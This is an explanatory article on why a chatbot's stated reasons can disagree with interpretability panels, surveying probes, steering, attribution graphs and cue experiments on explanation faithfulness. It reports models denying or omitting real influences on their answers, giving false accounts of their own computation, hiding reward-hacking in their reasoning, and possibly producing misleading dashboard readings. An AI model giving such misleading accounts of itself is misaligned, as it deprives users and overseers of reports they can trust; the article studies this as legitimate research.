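# When a chatbot's explanation and an interpretability panel disagree: finding the error and keeping users' trust accurate

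## Two accounts of one answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of writing to continue a text. A user can ask a chatbot why it gave a particular answer, and it will produce a *stated reason*, an explanation in its own words. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, offers another source of information. A *panel* is a display, separate from the chat text, that shows what an interpretability tool finds in the model's internal activity. Each value it shows, such as the age or income bracket the model attributes to the user, is a *reading*. The stated reason and the readings may disagree, and a user who sees both has to decide what to believe.

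A 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard shows how this can happen. They built TalkTuner, a prototype panel for Meta's openly available chatbot model LLaMa2Chat-13B. The chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers used the panel to set the model's internal picture of the user to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights, although the actual flights had not changed.

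This hypothetical example extends the case. Nobody touches the controls. A user chats for a few turns, then asks how to get to Hawaii, and the chatbot lists only connecting flights. The panel shows "socioeconomic status: lower, 82%". When the user asks why the chatbot offered no direct flight, it replies that it based its list on the available routes.

The chatbot's account is about airlines and the panel's is about the user, but they are also different kinds of claim. "I went by the available routes" is a claim about what caused the answer. The panel's reading is a claim about the model's internal state, made with 82% confidence, that the model represents this user as lower rather than middle or upper class. That figure does not measure how much the representation shaped the answer, and such a representation could persist through a whole conversation without affecting the choice of flights.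 Its influence is only suspected in the constructed case, but is hard to doubt in the real case, where changing the representation changed the answer.

### How a panel gets its readings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each layer of the network recomputes that list. A single activation seldom means anything a person would recognise, but many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. The activations lie further along that direction when the concept is present. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truth, political beliefs and the refusal of requests among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions.

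A *probe* is a small classifier that learns one direction. Its builders collect conversations in which they know the property of interest, record the model's activations, and fit a list of weights *w* that separates the cases. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no property, the probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where *a* is the list of activations, *w·a* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. The output *p* lies between 0 and 1, and a panel can print it as a percentage. The probe is a separate object from the chatbot. It learns from its builders' examples and can only report the categories they gave it.

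TalkTuner displays its readings of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. According to Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the probes recompute their confidence after every turn of the conversation, so users can watch the guesses change. In *Inside the Black Box*, a Harvard account of the project, Weaver (2025) writes that mentioning a transistor radio may be enough to put a user in the "older adult" group. After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time for the study's 19 participants. That figure excludes socioeconomic status, the attribute involved in the Hawaii case. The gender display has no non-binary category because Chen and colleagues found that both their generated training conversations and the probes trained on them confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

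Users can also change what they see. They can switch an attribute on, set it to "male" for instance, and have the chatbot answer again, in that example with more masculine clothes among its suggestions. The mechanism is *steering*, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model works:

a′ = a + N·v

Here *v* is the direction for the attribute and *N* sets the strength of the push. The chat history stays the same, so the user's words cannot explain a difference in the answer. As Chen and colleagues increased *N* to push LLaMa2Chat towards "upper class", it recommended increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars.

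The probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the ones that steered it best, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate set for control. The percentage on the panel and the button next to it therefore use different directions in the network. If pressing the button changes the answer, that is good evidence that the control direction influences the answer, but weaker evidence that the direction behind the percentage does.

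### How a stated reason comes about

The model produces its reply to "why no direct flight?" the same way it produces every other reply. It takes in the conversation so far, including its own answer about flights, and generates a continuation one token at a time. It has no written log of the earlier computation to consult. It generates "I went by the available routes" after giving the answer, and in human writing that is a common kind of reply to such a question, whatever computation produced the answer.

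The stated reason may still be useful. While generating the explanation, the model can draw on what it computed over the earlier turns, which may include information about the real influences on its answer. But the explanation can be just as fluent when the model doesn't use that information. Many newer chatbots also write out some reasoning before they answer. Unlike a later explanation, this reasoning can affect the answer, but it is also generated text and can leave out an influence.

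### The proposal for AI dashboards

The idea of putting a panel beside the chat came from Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, Harvard computer scientists who later advised the TalkTuner project. Weaver traces the idea to 2023, when Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. The chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her with masculine forms, revealing a guess about her gender that English grammar would have hidden. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms.

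In May 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg argued in *The System Model and the User Model* that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars and ovens do. They started from a hypothesis they called controversial, that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world they deal with. If so, two of these models should matter in almost any application. The User Model is the network's model of the person it is talking to. The System Model is its model of itself, which might include, for example, whether it is producing fiction or fact.

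Viégas and Wattenberg argued that a chatbot needs a dashboard even though it can already talk, because there may be things about its internal state that it cannot or will not put into words. Some of the most important ones, such as a negative judgement of the user, may also be simple enough to show with a warning light. Advertising platforms had long offered explanations like Google's "Why This Ad", but generally only on request, and those explanations drew on features that engineers had defined by hand. A dashboard would run all the time and report what the network had learned for itself. It would also give the user some information about the system that the system might not easily be able to access, as a safeguard in case a model ever worked against its user.

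They did not expect the readings to be perfect, but thought that imperfect ones could be useful. Their example was the touchscreen in a Tesla, which shows the surrounding traffic as the car's software detects it. At a stop light, the neighbouring cars sometimes jump between lanes on the screen, which reminds the driver that the software can misread the traffic.

Viégas and Wattenberg also warn in the essay that a malicious user might use the display to get the model into a harmful state faster, and that a model might learn to produce misleading readings. Some accurate readings could be unwelcome, such as a coding assistant's estimate of a programmer's skill. They acknowledge in passing that asking a chatbot the right questions might also reveal its internal models, but they do not discuss what a user should conclude if the chatbot's answers and the dials disagreed.

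Viégas and Wattenberg described all of this as speculation. They had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of a User Model in any large system. A year later, TalkTuner provided some evidence of one in LLaMa2Chat. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) returned to the proposal in *Dashboards for AI* and put more weight on control. They compared steerable dashboards to the altimeter and artificial horizon, which made aircraft safer to fly. They also argued that a panel need not explain the whole network, since a few important dimensions might give users a worthwhile degree of transparency.

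### Panels since then, and their users

There are still few panels for lay users. TalkTuner shows what a model infers about the user, while later prototypes from the MIT Media Lab show the chatbot's own tendencies. *Neural Transparency* (2025) presents a display for people who design their own chatbot. Before users start talking to the chatbot, the display predicts from their instructions how strongly it will show various traits. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, put this kind of display beside an ongoing chat with Llama-3.1-8B, another of Meta's open models. A sunburst chart tracks six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or give way to their opinions).

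Their readings do not come from a classifier of the TalkTuner type. For each trait, Karny and colleagues had the model answer 40 questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the activations over each set of answers, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction *v*. The score on the panel is

s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

which expresses how far the current activations *a* extend along that direction, in units of the direction's own length ‖v‖. The score has no built-in ceiling and is not a probability, so it should not be read like the 82% in the Hawaii example. The panel takes *a* from the last token of the user's message, before the chatbot has written a word of its reply. Such a reading comes before the answer, whereas a stated reason comes after it.

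Researchers have richer tools, such as Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where people with a technical background can explore the internal features of language models. One of its demonstrations plots a conversation along the "Assistant Axis", a direction that represents a model's default helpful manner. When the conversation moves away from that manner, the model is more likely to behave in uncharacteristic or harmful ways. Circuit Tracer lets technical users follow the connections between features that lead to an answer. Many features of this kind come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many components without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. They aren't limited to a fixed list of categories like TalkTuner's, but somebody has to work out what each component means.

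A newer group of tools describes activations in sentences. Huang and colleagues explain the general method, which is to extract a model's activations, feed them into an auxiliary language model, and ask it a question about them. Some versions, such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, train the auxiliary model on questions with known answers. Natural Language Autoencoders instead train it to produce descriptions from which the original activations can be reconstructed. Safety auditors use these tools to look for things missing from a model's output, such as hidden motives or signs that it has recognised a test. On a panel, the tools' descriptions would look much like a chatbot's stated reason, and a language model would have written them too. Their input would be the activations themselves, but they could still contain errors of their own.

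No widely used chat product appears to show its users a panel of any of these kinds, though the evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues, who mapped the existing interfaces, found that most serve expert auditors and few serve lay users, and Karny and colleagues describe current chat interfaces as showing only a model's outputs. Viégas and Wattenberg mention displays with user controls from the start-up Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce, though neither addresses the User Model directly. One obstacle is that most interpretability methods need the model's weights and activations, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and companies often keep these private for their strongest models. Outsiders can build a panel for Llama, but only the company that runs a closed model, or someone it gives access to, can build one for that model.

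### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Whether a panel helps its users depends on how it affects their trust, but the everyday word covers several things that don't always occur together. *Trust* is a user's belief that the system will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on what the system says, and measuring it requires data on behaviour. The traveller in the Hawaii case may think highly of the chatbot and still check an airline's website before booking. Another may distrust it but book the connecting flight anyway because they are short of time.

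*Calibrated trust* is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Suppose the chatbot gives sound advice on what to pack for Hawaii but leaves out direct flights when it infers that the user is poor. A traveller with calibrated trust would follow the packing list and check the flights. A panel that made the traveller distrust both would lower trust without calibrating it. A panel that made the traveller trust both would be worse, because the traveller would be less likely to notice the missing flights.

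Neither higher nor lower trust is therefore a good measure of a panel's success. A study has to establish where the system is reliable and then check whether users' confidence matches. Karny and colleagues came close to this with 246 participants, who predicted how a chatbot would behave and later judged how it had behaved. Those with a panel did better at both tasks than those without. However, the tasks concerned the chatbot's traits, and the chat contained no competing explanation. Huang and colleagues report less encouraging results for older kinds of AI explanation, which often made a negligible difference to over-reliance or calibrated trust, even where they changed how much people trusted the system.

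## Deciding whether the two accounts really conflict

"I went by the available routes" and "socioeconomic status: lower, 82%" are about different things, so the wording alone does not show whether they conflict. A reviewer can compare them by restating each account as a prediction about what would change the answer. The accounts conflict if those predictions differ for the same changed question, but if the predictions agree, the accounts may only describe the answer at different levels.

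Researchers have proposed scoring a model's explanations of itself in a similar way. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models to be consistent with themselves, uses the example of a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". A researcher replaces some of the activations with those from the same sentence about Rome and checks whether the answer flips to "Italy". The model also has to explain its own workings, for instance by naming the layer in which it retrieves the location of Paris. Its explanation receives the score

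φ = 1[the explanation accounts for the change in output] − 1

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the swap scores 0, and one that fails to do so scores −1. How convincing it sounds makes no difference.

That score requires an experiment. Someone with only a chat window and a panel can still compare predictions, though this shows only whether the accounts conflict and not which of them is right. The comparison takes four steps:

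1. Pick out the part of the answer that needs explaining. "Why did the list leave out direct flights?" works better than "Why this answer?", because it names an alternative.
2. Write the stated reason as a prediction. It helps to ask for the reason in several wordings, since self-reports can be highly sensitive to the prompt, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. If the reasons vary, there is no single account for the panel to contradict.
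3. Write the reading as a prediction. Since a reading only describes a state of the model, add the assumption that this state influenced the answer, and write that down too.
4. Look for a changed question on which both accounts predict an answer, and compare the two predictions.

### Contradictions and omissions

Sometimes the chatbot denies what the panel shows. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, the study that introduced TalkTuner, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMa2Chat to name the user's gender at the end of a conversation. In 88% of conversations it replied that it could not make assumptions, but a probe on its activations identified the gender correctly in 94% of the test conversations. When the researchers started its reply with "I think the gender of this user is", the model gave the right answer 86% of the time.

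The refusal contains two claims. The first, that the chatbot will not guess, may accurately describe its policy. The second is that it cannot make assumptions about gender. If that is true, its advice on how to style the user's hair for a formal event should be the same whichever gender the model represents. If the panel's reading is correct and the represented gender influences the advice, the suggested styles should differ. When Chen and colleagues steered the representation each way, the chatbot suggested a fade for a man and a French twist for a woman.

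A stated reason can also leave out an influence without denying it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, began multiple-choice questions by stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they seldom mentioned the expert when explaining their choice.

Suppose one of these models attributes its choice to the content of the question, while a panel indicates that the expert's opinion influenced it. If the explanation means that the content was the whole reason, removing the expert's remark should not change the answer, and the explanation contradicts the panel. If it means that the content was only part of the reason, it omits the expert's influence but doesn't contradict the panel. The wording seldom shows which is meant, but asking the model whether it would have chosen the same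 option without the expert's remark can settle it. If the model answers yes, the accounts conflict; if it answers no, they agree and the first explanation was incomplete.

When an explanation leaves out an influence, the omission does not show why. Eftekharizadeh notes that the transcript looks the same whether the computation behind the explanation never used the expert's remark or used it without mentioning it.

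The reason the chatbot gives instead may also be false. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a line into their written reasoning saying that they must avoid Einstein. In one example, the model left Einstein out and, when asked why, said that he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. If that were the reason, the model would leave him out even without the inserted line. But across 50 questions of this type, models without such a line included the expected name in over 99% of their lists. Recording such a case only as an omission would understate the problem, because the chatbot also gave a reason that leads to a wrong prediction.

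### Justifying an answer and explaining its cause

Someone who asks "Why did you say that?" may want a justification or a cause. A justification succeeds if the grounds it gives for accepting the answer are true and support it, while a causal explanation succeeds if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what produced the answer. Someone who spells "receive" from memory can justify the spelling with the rule "i before e except after c", even though they didn't use the rule when they wrote the word.

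*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) makes a related distinction between faithful explanations and plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. Even an entirely correct justification can misdescribe what caused the chatbot's output.

Arithmetic provides a clear example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal features contribute to its answer, and found two paths that run in parallel:

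- The approximate path starts from the rough size of the numbers. Its features combine something near 36 with something near 60 and produce "the sum is near 92".
- The last-digit path starts from the facts that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A feature for this pair works like a memorised entry in an addition table and produces "the sum ends in 5".

Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. No step in the graph carries a one. The approximate path has already placed the sum in the nineties, so the tens digit can be found without first adding the ones.

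Lindsey and colleagues then gave the model the sum in a chat and asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The graph for this conversation contained the same addition features as the graph for the sum alone.

The two accounts predict different effects from disabling the features that handle last digits. If the model carries, the tens column may lose its extra 1 and the answer may drop into the eighties. If it uses parallel paths, the answer should stay in the nineties with a wrong last digit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. That answer alone doesn't settle the question, since a model that carries would also reach 98 if it treated the ones column as 9 + 9. The stronger evidence for parallel paths is that the features for the approximate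 sum stayed mostly intact while the last-digit path collapsed.

The model's reply can reasonably be called a false report. Asked how it got the answer, it described a sequence of operations in the first person and past tense, including a carry that the graph does not contain. Lindsey and colleagues treat the reply as a sign that the model lacks "metacognitive" insight into its own ability. They suggest that it learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but adds using whatever circuits training produces.

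One argument for calling the reply a correct justification is that "How did you get that?" usually means "Show your working" in a classroom, and the reply does this in steps that anyone can check. The reply also reflects part of the computation, since the model does look up 6 + 9. The graph, moreover, is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. They might have missed a way that the model carries the 1.

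That possibility is a reason for caution, but the evidence so far favours the parallel paths. The reply is best described as a correct justification and a false report of the cause. The justification is enough for checking a restaurant bill, but predicting which sums the model is likely to get wrong requires knowing the cause, because a method that carries will probably fail on different sums from one that combines rough sizes with memorised digits. A panel is meant to show causes, so the addition case counts as a conflict when comparing the two accounts.

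Developers could in principle remove such a mismatch by changing either the model's explanation or its behavior. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) mentions training a model to behave as its explanations describe, since the explanations may be the better standard even where they describe the model inaccurately. In this example, developers would have to train the model to carry.

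### Apparent conflicts

Accounts can differ in level or detail without disagreeing. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If it explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, an attribution graph would look quite different, with features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". But both accounts include Texas as the intermediate step, and both predict "Sacramento" if the question is about Oakland instead. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model did answer "Sacramento". The graph also includes a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. An explanation that omits this shortcut is incomplete, but the panel does not contradict it.

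Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, describe similar disagreements between older explanation methods. LIME and SHAP, two tools that score how much each input contributed to a prediction, can produce different scores for the same prediction even if both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions. The researchers recommend checking faithfulness first and call explanations "contradictory" only if they have passed that check. Neither a chatbot's stated reason nor a panel's reading can be assumed to have passed, so either could be wrong.

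The two accounts can also seem to conflict because they describe different moments. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the second line began, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the model went on to write a line ending in "rabbit". Steering these features changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. If a chatbot says it chose the rhyme in advance, but a panel that reads the activations halfway through the line shows no planned word, both could be right.

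When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it is harder to choose when to read its activations. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had the open model Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. When the model reasoned first, its decision became readable from the activations only during the reasoning, so an earlier reading could miss it. A reading at the very end can also mislead, because the model may have already written its decision down and the probe may only be recovering that text.

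Some disagreements exist only because of where the panel's designers set a threshold. A panel that estimates the user's income might print "lower" for any score above 50% and "unknown" otherwise. A score of 52% would then seem to contradict a chatbot that says it has no idea of the user's income, but raising the threshold to 55% would remove the disagreement without changing the model. Mendi and Bent saw a related effect when one of their retrained models seemed to have become worse at its task. The decline appeared only when the training examples contained more occasions for speaking up than the conversations the model would meet in use. The model's threshold for speaking up had shifted, but its ability to distinguish those occasions from others had hardly changed on a measure that uses no threshold.

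### The Hawaii flights

In the hypothetical Hawaii conversation, the question is why the chatbot listed no direct flights. If its explanation, "I went by the available routes", is correct, the list should change with the routes but stay the same for a richer traveller. If we also assume that the status shown on the panel influenced the list, direct flights should appear when the model represents the user as upper class. One suitable test is to keep the trip and the routes the same but have the question come from a user who seems wealthy.

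The assumption has some support. Chen and colleagues steered the representation of status up and down on 30 questions, one of them about travelling from Los Angeles to Hawaii. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the statuses for 97% of the questions, where guessing would give about 50%. The figure was still 93% when they steered along the direction that produces the panel's percentage. So this representation can influence LLaMa2Chat's answers when researchers steer it strongly, but its influence on this list remains an assumption.

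The timing of the reading also needs checking. To get its percentages, TalkTuner adds an unfinished sentence after the user's message, "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", and reads the activations at the end of it. The model does not process this sentence when it writes its reply about flights, so the reading may show what the model can infer about status rather than what it was using. However, probes at the end of the user's message, just before the reply, also identified status in 95% of the generated test conversations, so the information is probably available when the reply begins. The reading should also come from the turn in which the chatbot listed the flights, because three participants in the TalkTuner study noticed that the user model changed frequently.

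A reading of 82% would exceed most reasonable thresholds. But TalkTuner has a separate probe for each category and shows only the top-scoring one by default, so "middle" could score almost as high. Opening the menu would show whether it does.

If the reading passes these checks, it is still unclear whether the chatbot meant the routes as its only reason. The user can ask whether it would have listed the same flights for a wealthier traveller. If it says yes, the accounts conflict. For a traveller from Los Angeles, the stated reason would also not justify the answer, because airlines fly direct from there to Hawaii. In the addition case, the chatbot's account of carrying the one at least supported a correct answer.

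The table puts the checks in a practical order. Start at the top and stop at the first row that applies.

| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Would a slightly different threshold remove the disagreement? | No conflict yet. Look at the scores, not the label. |
| Does the reading come from a different moment than the one the chatbot describes? | The accounts are not comparable. Get a reading from the right moment. |
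| Does the stated reason make no prediction about the influence on the panel? | Omission. Ask whether the answer would change without that influence. |
| Do both accounts predict the same answers to the changed questions? | Difference of level or detail. No conflict. |
| Do the predictions differ, although the stated reason is a sound argument for the answer? | Correct justification, but a conflict about the cause. |
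| Do the predictions differ, and the stated reason is not a sound argument either? | Conflict. Test which account is right, and check the answer itself. |

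## How reliable the chatbot's account of itself is

Nobody can tell from the wording of "I went by the available routes" whether it is true. Researchers can measure how often chatbots' explanations name the real influence on an answer, but they first have to know what that influence was, so they usually plant one.

### The cue experiment

A *cue* is a piece of text that points to one particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Experimenters ask a model a question without the cue and then with it. If the answer switches to the one the cue points to, they treat the cue as an influence and check whether the model's explanation acknowledges it. The main result is

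acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue) / (all switched answers)

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first option was the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

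A single comparison can give a wrong estimate of a cue's influence, because a model may answer the same question differently by chance. The rate also makes a model look more reliable than it is if the model says every cue influenced its answer, including cues that made no difference. Some newer versions of the experiment correct for both problems.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions. Some applied social pressure, such as an expert's opinion or a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. Others offered a shortcut, such as an answer key in the question's metadata. According to Young's summary, when a cue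 influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when the cue was left out.

The Anthropic study also examined reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Rewarding correct answers made the reasoning modestly more faithful, but the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit the cues for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

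Young repeated the cue experiment on 12 open models and found 10,276 switched answers. The models acknowledged the cue in their reasoning for 70% of these answers, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often. The rate also varied by type of cue, from 79% for an answer key obtained without permission to 54% for an expert's opinion and 36% for a supposed earlier answer.

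These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a judge model, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the cue. For expert opinions, the judge's rate was 54%, while a second method that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said" gave 97%. Both methods examined the same texts, so the reasoning apparently often mentioned the expert without presenting the opinion as a reason. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice the Anthropic figure. More explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may all have contributed to the difference.

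An opinion stated in the prompt is a fairly easy influence for a model to report. A panel like TalkTuner's shows what the model has inferred about the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open models information about a user, such as whether the user was an expert or a novice in the subject. Sometimes a summary stated this outright, and sometimes the models had to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The information arrived either in the user's message or as tool output.

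Gema and colleagues checked whether a model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the preference. Every model recorded such decisions less often when it had to infer the preference, and also when the information came through a tool rather than a user message. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 11 models they checked identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. The study does not prove that the preference caused each answer, but it excludes cases where the model took a firm position without the information.

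Someone who reads the chatbot's reasoning may therefore learn little more than someone who reads only its answer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers, and it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score was at most 0.02 lower when it saw the answers without the reasoning.

Models also fail to mention some influences that nobody planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in seven models' decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions. They found that characteristics such as English proficiency and formal writing shifted decisions, although the models' reasoning did not cite them as justification.

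### Explanations in the answer or after it

Many users see only the answer, which tends to disclose less than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the cue in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. However, Young asked the models only to select an option, so they had little reason to discuss the cue in their answers.

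Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity in *Did the Model Use That?* by telling models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on, or "none". They asked 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a tentative suggestion from a user. To measure influence, they collected four more answers to each question without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it and gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. It counted as non-influential if the model rejected it, or adopted it but gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

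The 11 frontier models rarely adopted wrong suggestions, but when a suggestion did change their answer, nine of them credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two credited suggestions more often, including many that had not changed their answers.

The table gives the results for five of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates for a user who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the suggestion influenced the answer. For Claude Opus 5.5, a line crediting the suggestion raises that chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. A line that does not credit it leaves the chance at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98), or 48%. These results are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

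| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Chance of influence if credited | Chance of influence if not credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 81% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 82% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 52% | 45% |

With most of these models, users can infer almost nothing when the model doesn't mention a suggestion. An acknowledgement is fairly good evidence that the suggestion affected the answer, except from GPT-5 mini, which credits suggestions nearly as often when they made no difference as when they did.

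A model that often acknowledges one kind of influence may rarely acknowledge another. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged influential suggestions from users only 8% of the time, but it acknowledged an answer key in its operator's instructions in 92% of the 40 cases where the key influenced its answer. GPT-5 never acknowledged the key, though the key influenced its answer in only eight cases. *Beyond What They Say* (2026), a small test that put misleading cues in questions about images, found similar variation between tasks. The model gpt-6-luna switched its answer in 19 of 22 cases on one task and never acknowledged the cue, but on another task it acknowledged the cue in half of the 12 cases where it switched.

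Chatbots may also rarely acknowledge hints when the stakes are high. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini medical questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and they switched to the hinted answer in 72% to 82% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

In these experiments, the acknowledgement could appear in the original reply, but the Hawaii traveller asks for the reason in a later turn. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this kind of follow-up by asking models "why did you answer X?" Models without special training almost never named the planted hint. The researchers also showed the transcripts to Claude Opus and asked why the other model had answered that way. When the hint was a user's opinion, Opus named it as the reason almost every time, whether or not it had affected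 the answer. Neither the models' own explanations nor Opus's could distinguish the cases where the hint had mattered from those where it hadn't.

### Why stated reasons go wrong

Eftekharizadeh points out that nothing guarantees a later explanation draws on whatever produced the answer. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who rate a chatbot's replies can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable and supports the answer, but they cannot see the activations, so their ratings cannot favour a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one that sounds equally good. Rewards for correct answers don't require a faithful explanation either, which fits the Anthropic study's finding of less than 2%.

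Training can also teach a model to deny certain things about itself, which may be why LLaMa2Chat wrote that it could not make assumptions about gender. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites evidence that a model may suppress a signal about its internal state in what it writes, but that researchers can still recover the signal from the scores the model gives to possible next words.

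A flattering bias also makes a chatbot's account of itself less reliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in harmful ways, and how often capable AI agents in general would. The models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average.

Some evidence bears on whether a model in such cases is withholding the relevant information or lacks it. When researchers planted a cue, the model's written reasoning showed that it had at least registered the cue. To test what models know about their general tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique in which the respondent reports only how many statements on a list are true, so that no single admission is visible. Where direct questions had failed to reveal self-knowledge, this technique found none hidden either.

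### Evidence that models have some access

A chatbot's explanation of itself would deserve more trust if the model could draw on information about itself that outsiders lack. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person, who usually knows that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists privileged access among the core hypotheses of interpretability research, and several experiments support a limited form of it.

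Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations. As a control, they trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons behind choices more directly, in an experiment that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes in its review of the field. They trained two models to choose between options according to target weights for each attribute. The models learned the weights well. On new choices, the weights they used correlated with the targets at 0.84 and 0.87, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the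 weights actually in use at only 0.54 and 0.50. The models could partly report what drove their choices, but a user who relied on these reports would often misjudge how much an attribute mattered.

In his *concept injection* experiments, Lindsey (2025) directly changed a model's internal state. While the model processed an unrelated request, he added the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and then tested whether the model could report the change. Nothing in the conversation reveals the injected concept, so an outside reader cannot infer it. Such a test also needs trials without an injection, because otherwise a model that always claims to notice something would appear to succeed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* treats Lindsey's result as a demonstration of privileged access.

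In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey reserves the word "introspection" for access to internal states. He prefers "self-modelling" for what Binder's team tested, which is knowledge of facts such as how the model would respond in a given scenario. A traveller who asks why the chatbot left out direct flights needs more than either ability, because the chatbot would have to report which state influenced its answer. A model might notice a concept that researchers have injected and still be unable to say what led it to omit the flights.

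### Comparisons with an outside observer

A model's correct report about itself is weaker evidence of self-knowledge if another model can do as well from the same text. For example, a model can sometimes report correctly whether its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes work by Song and colleagues (2025) in which the reports followed the style of the text. A model that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as accurately.

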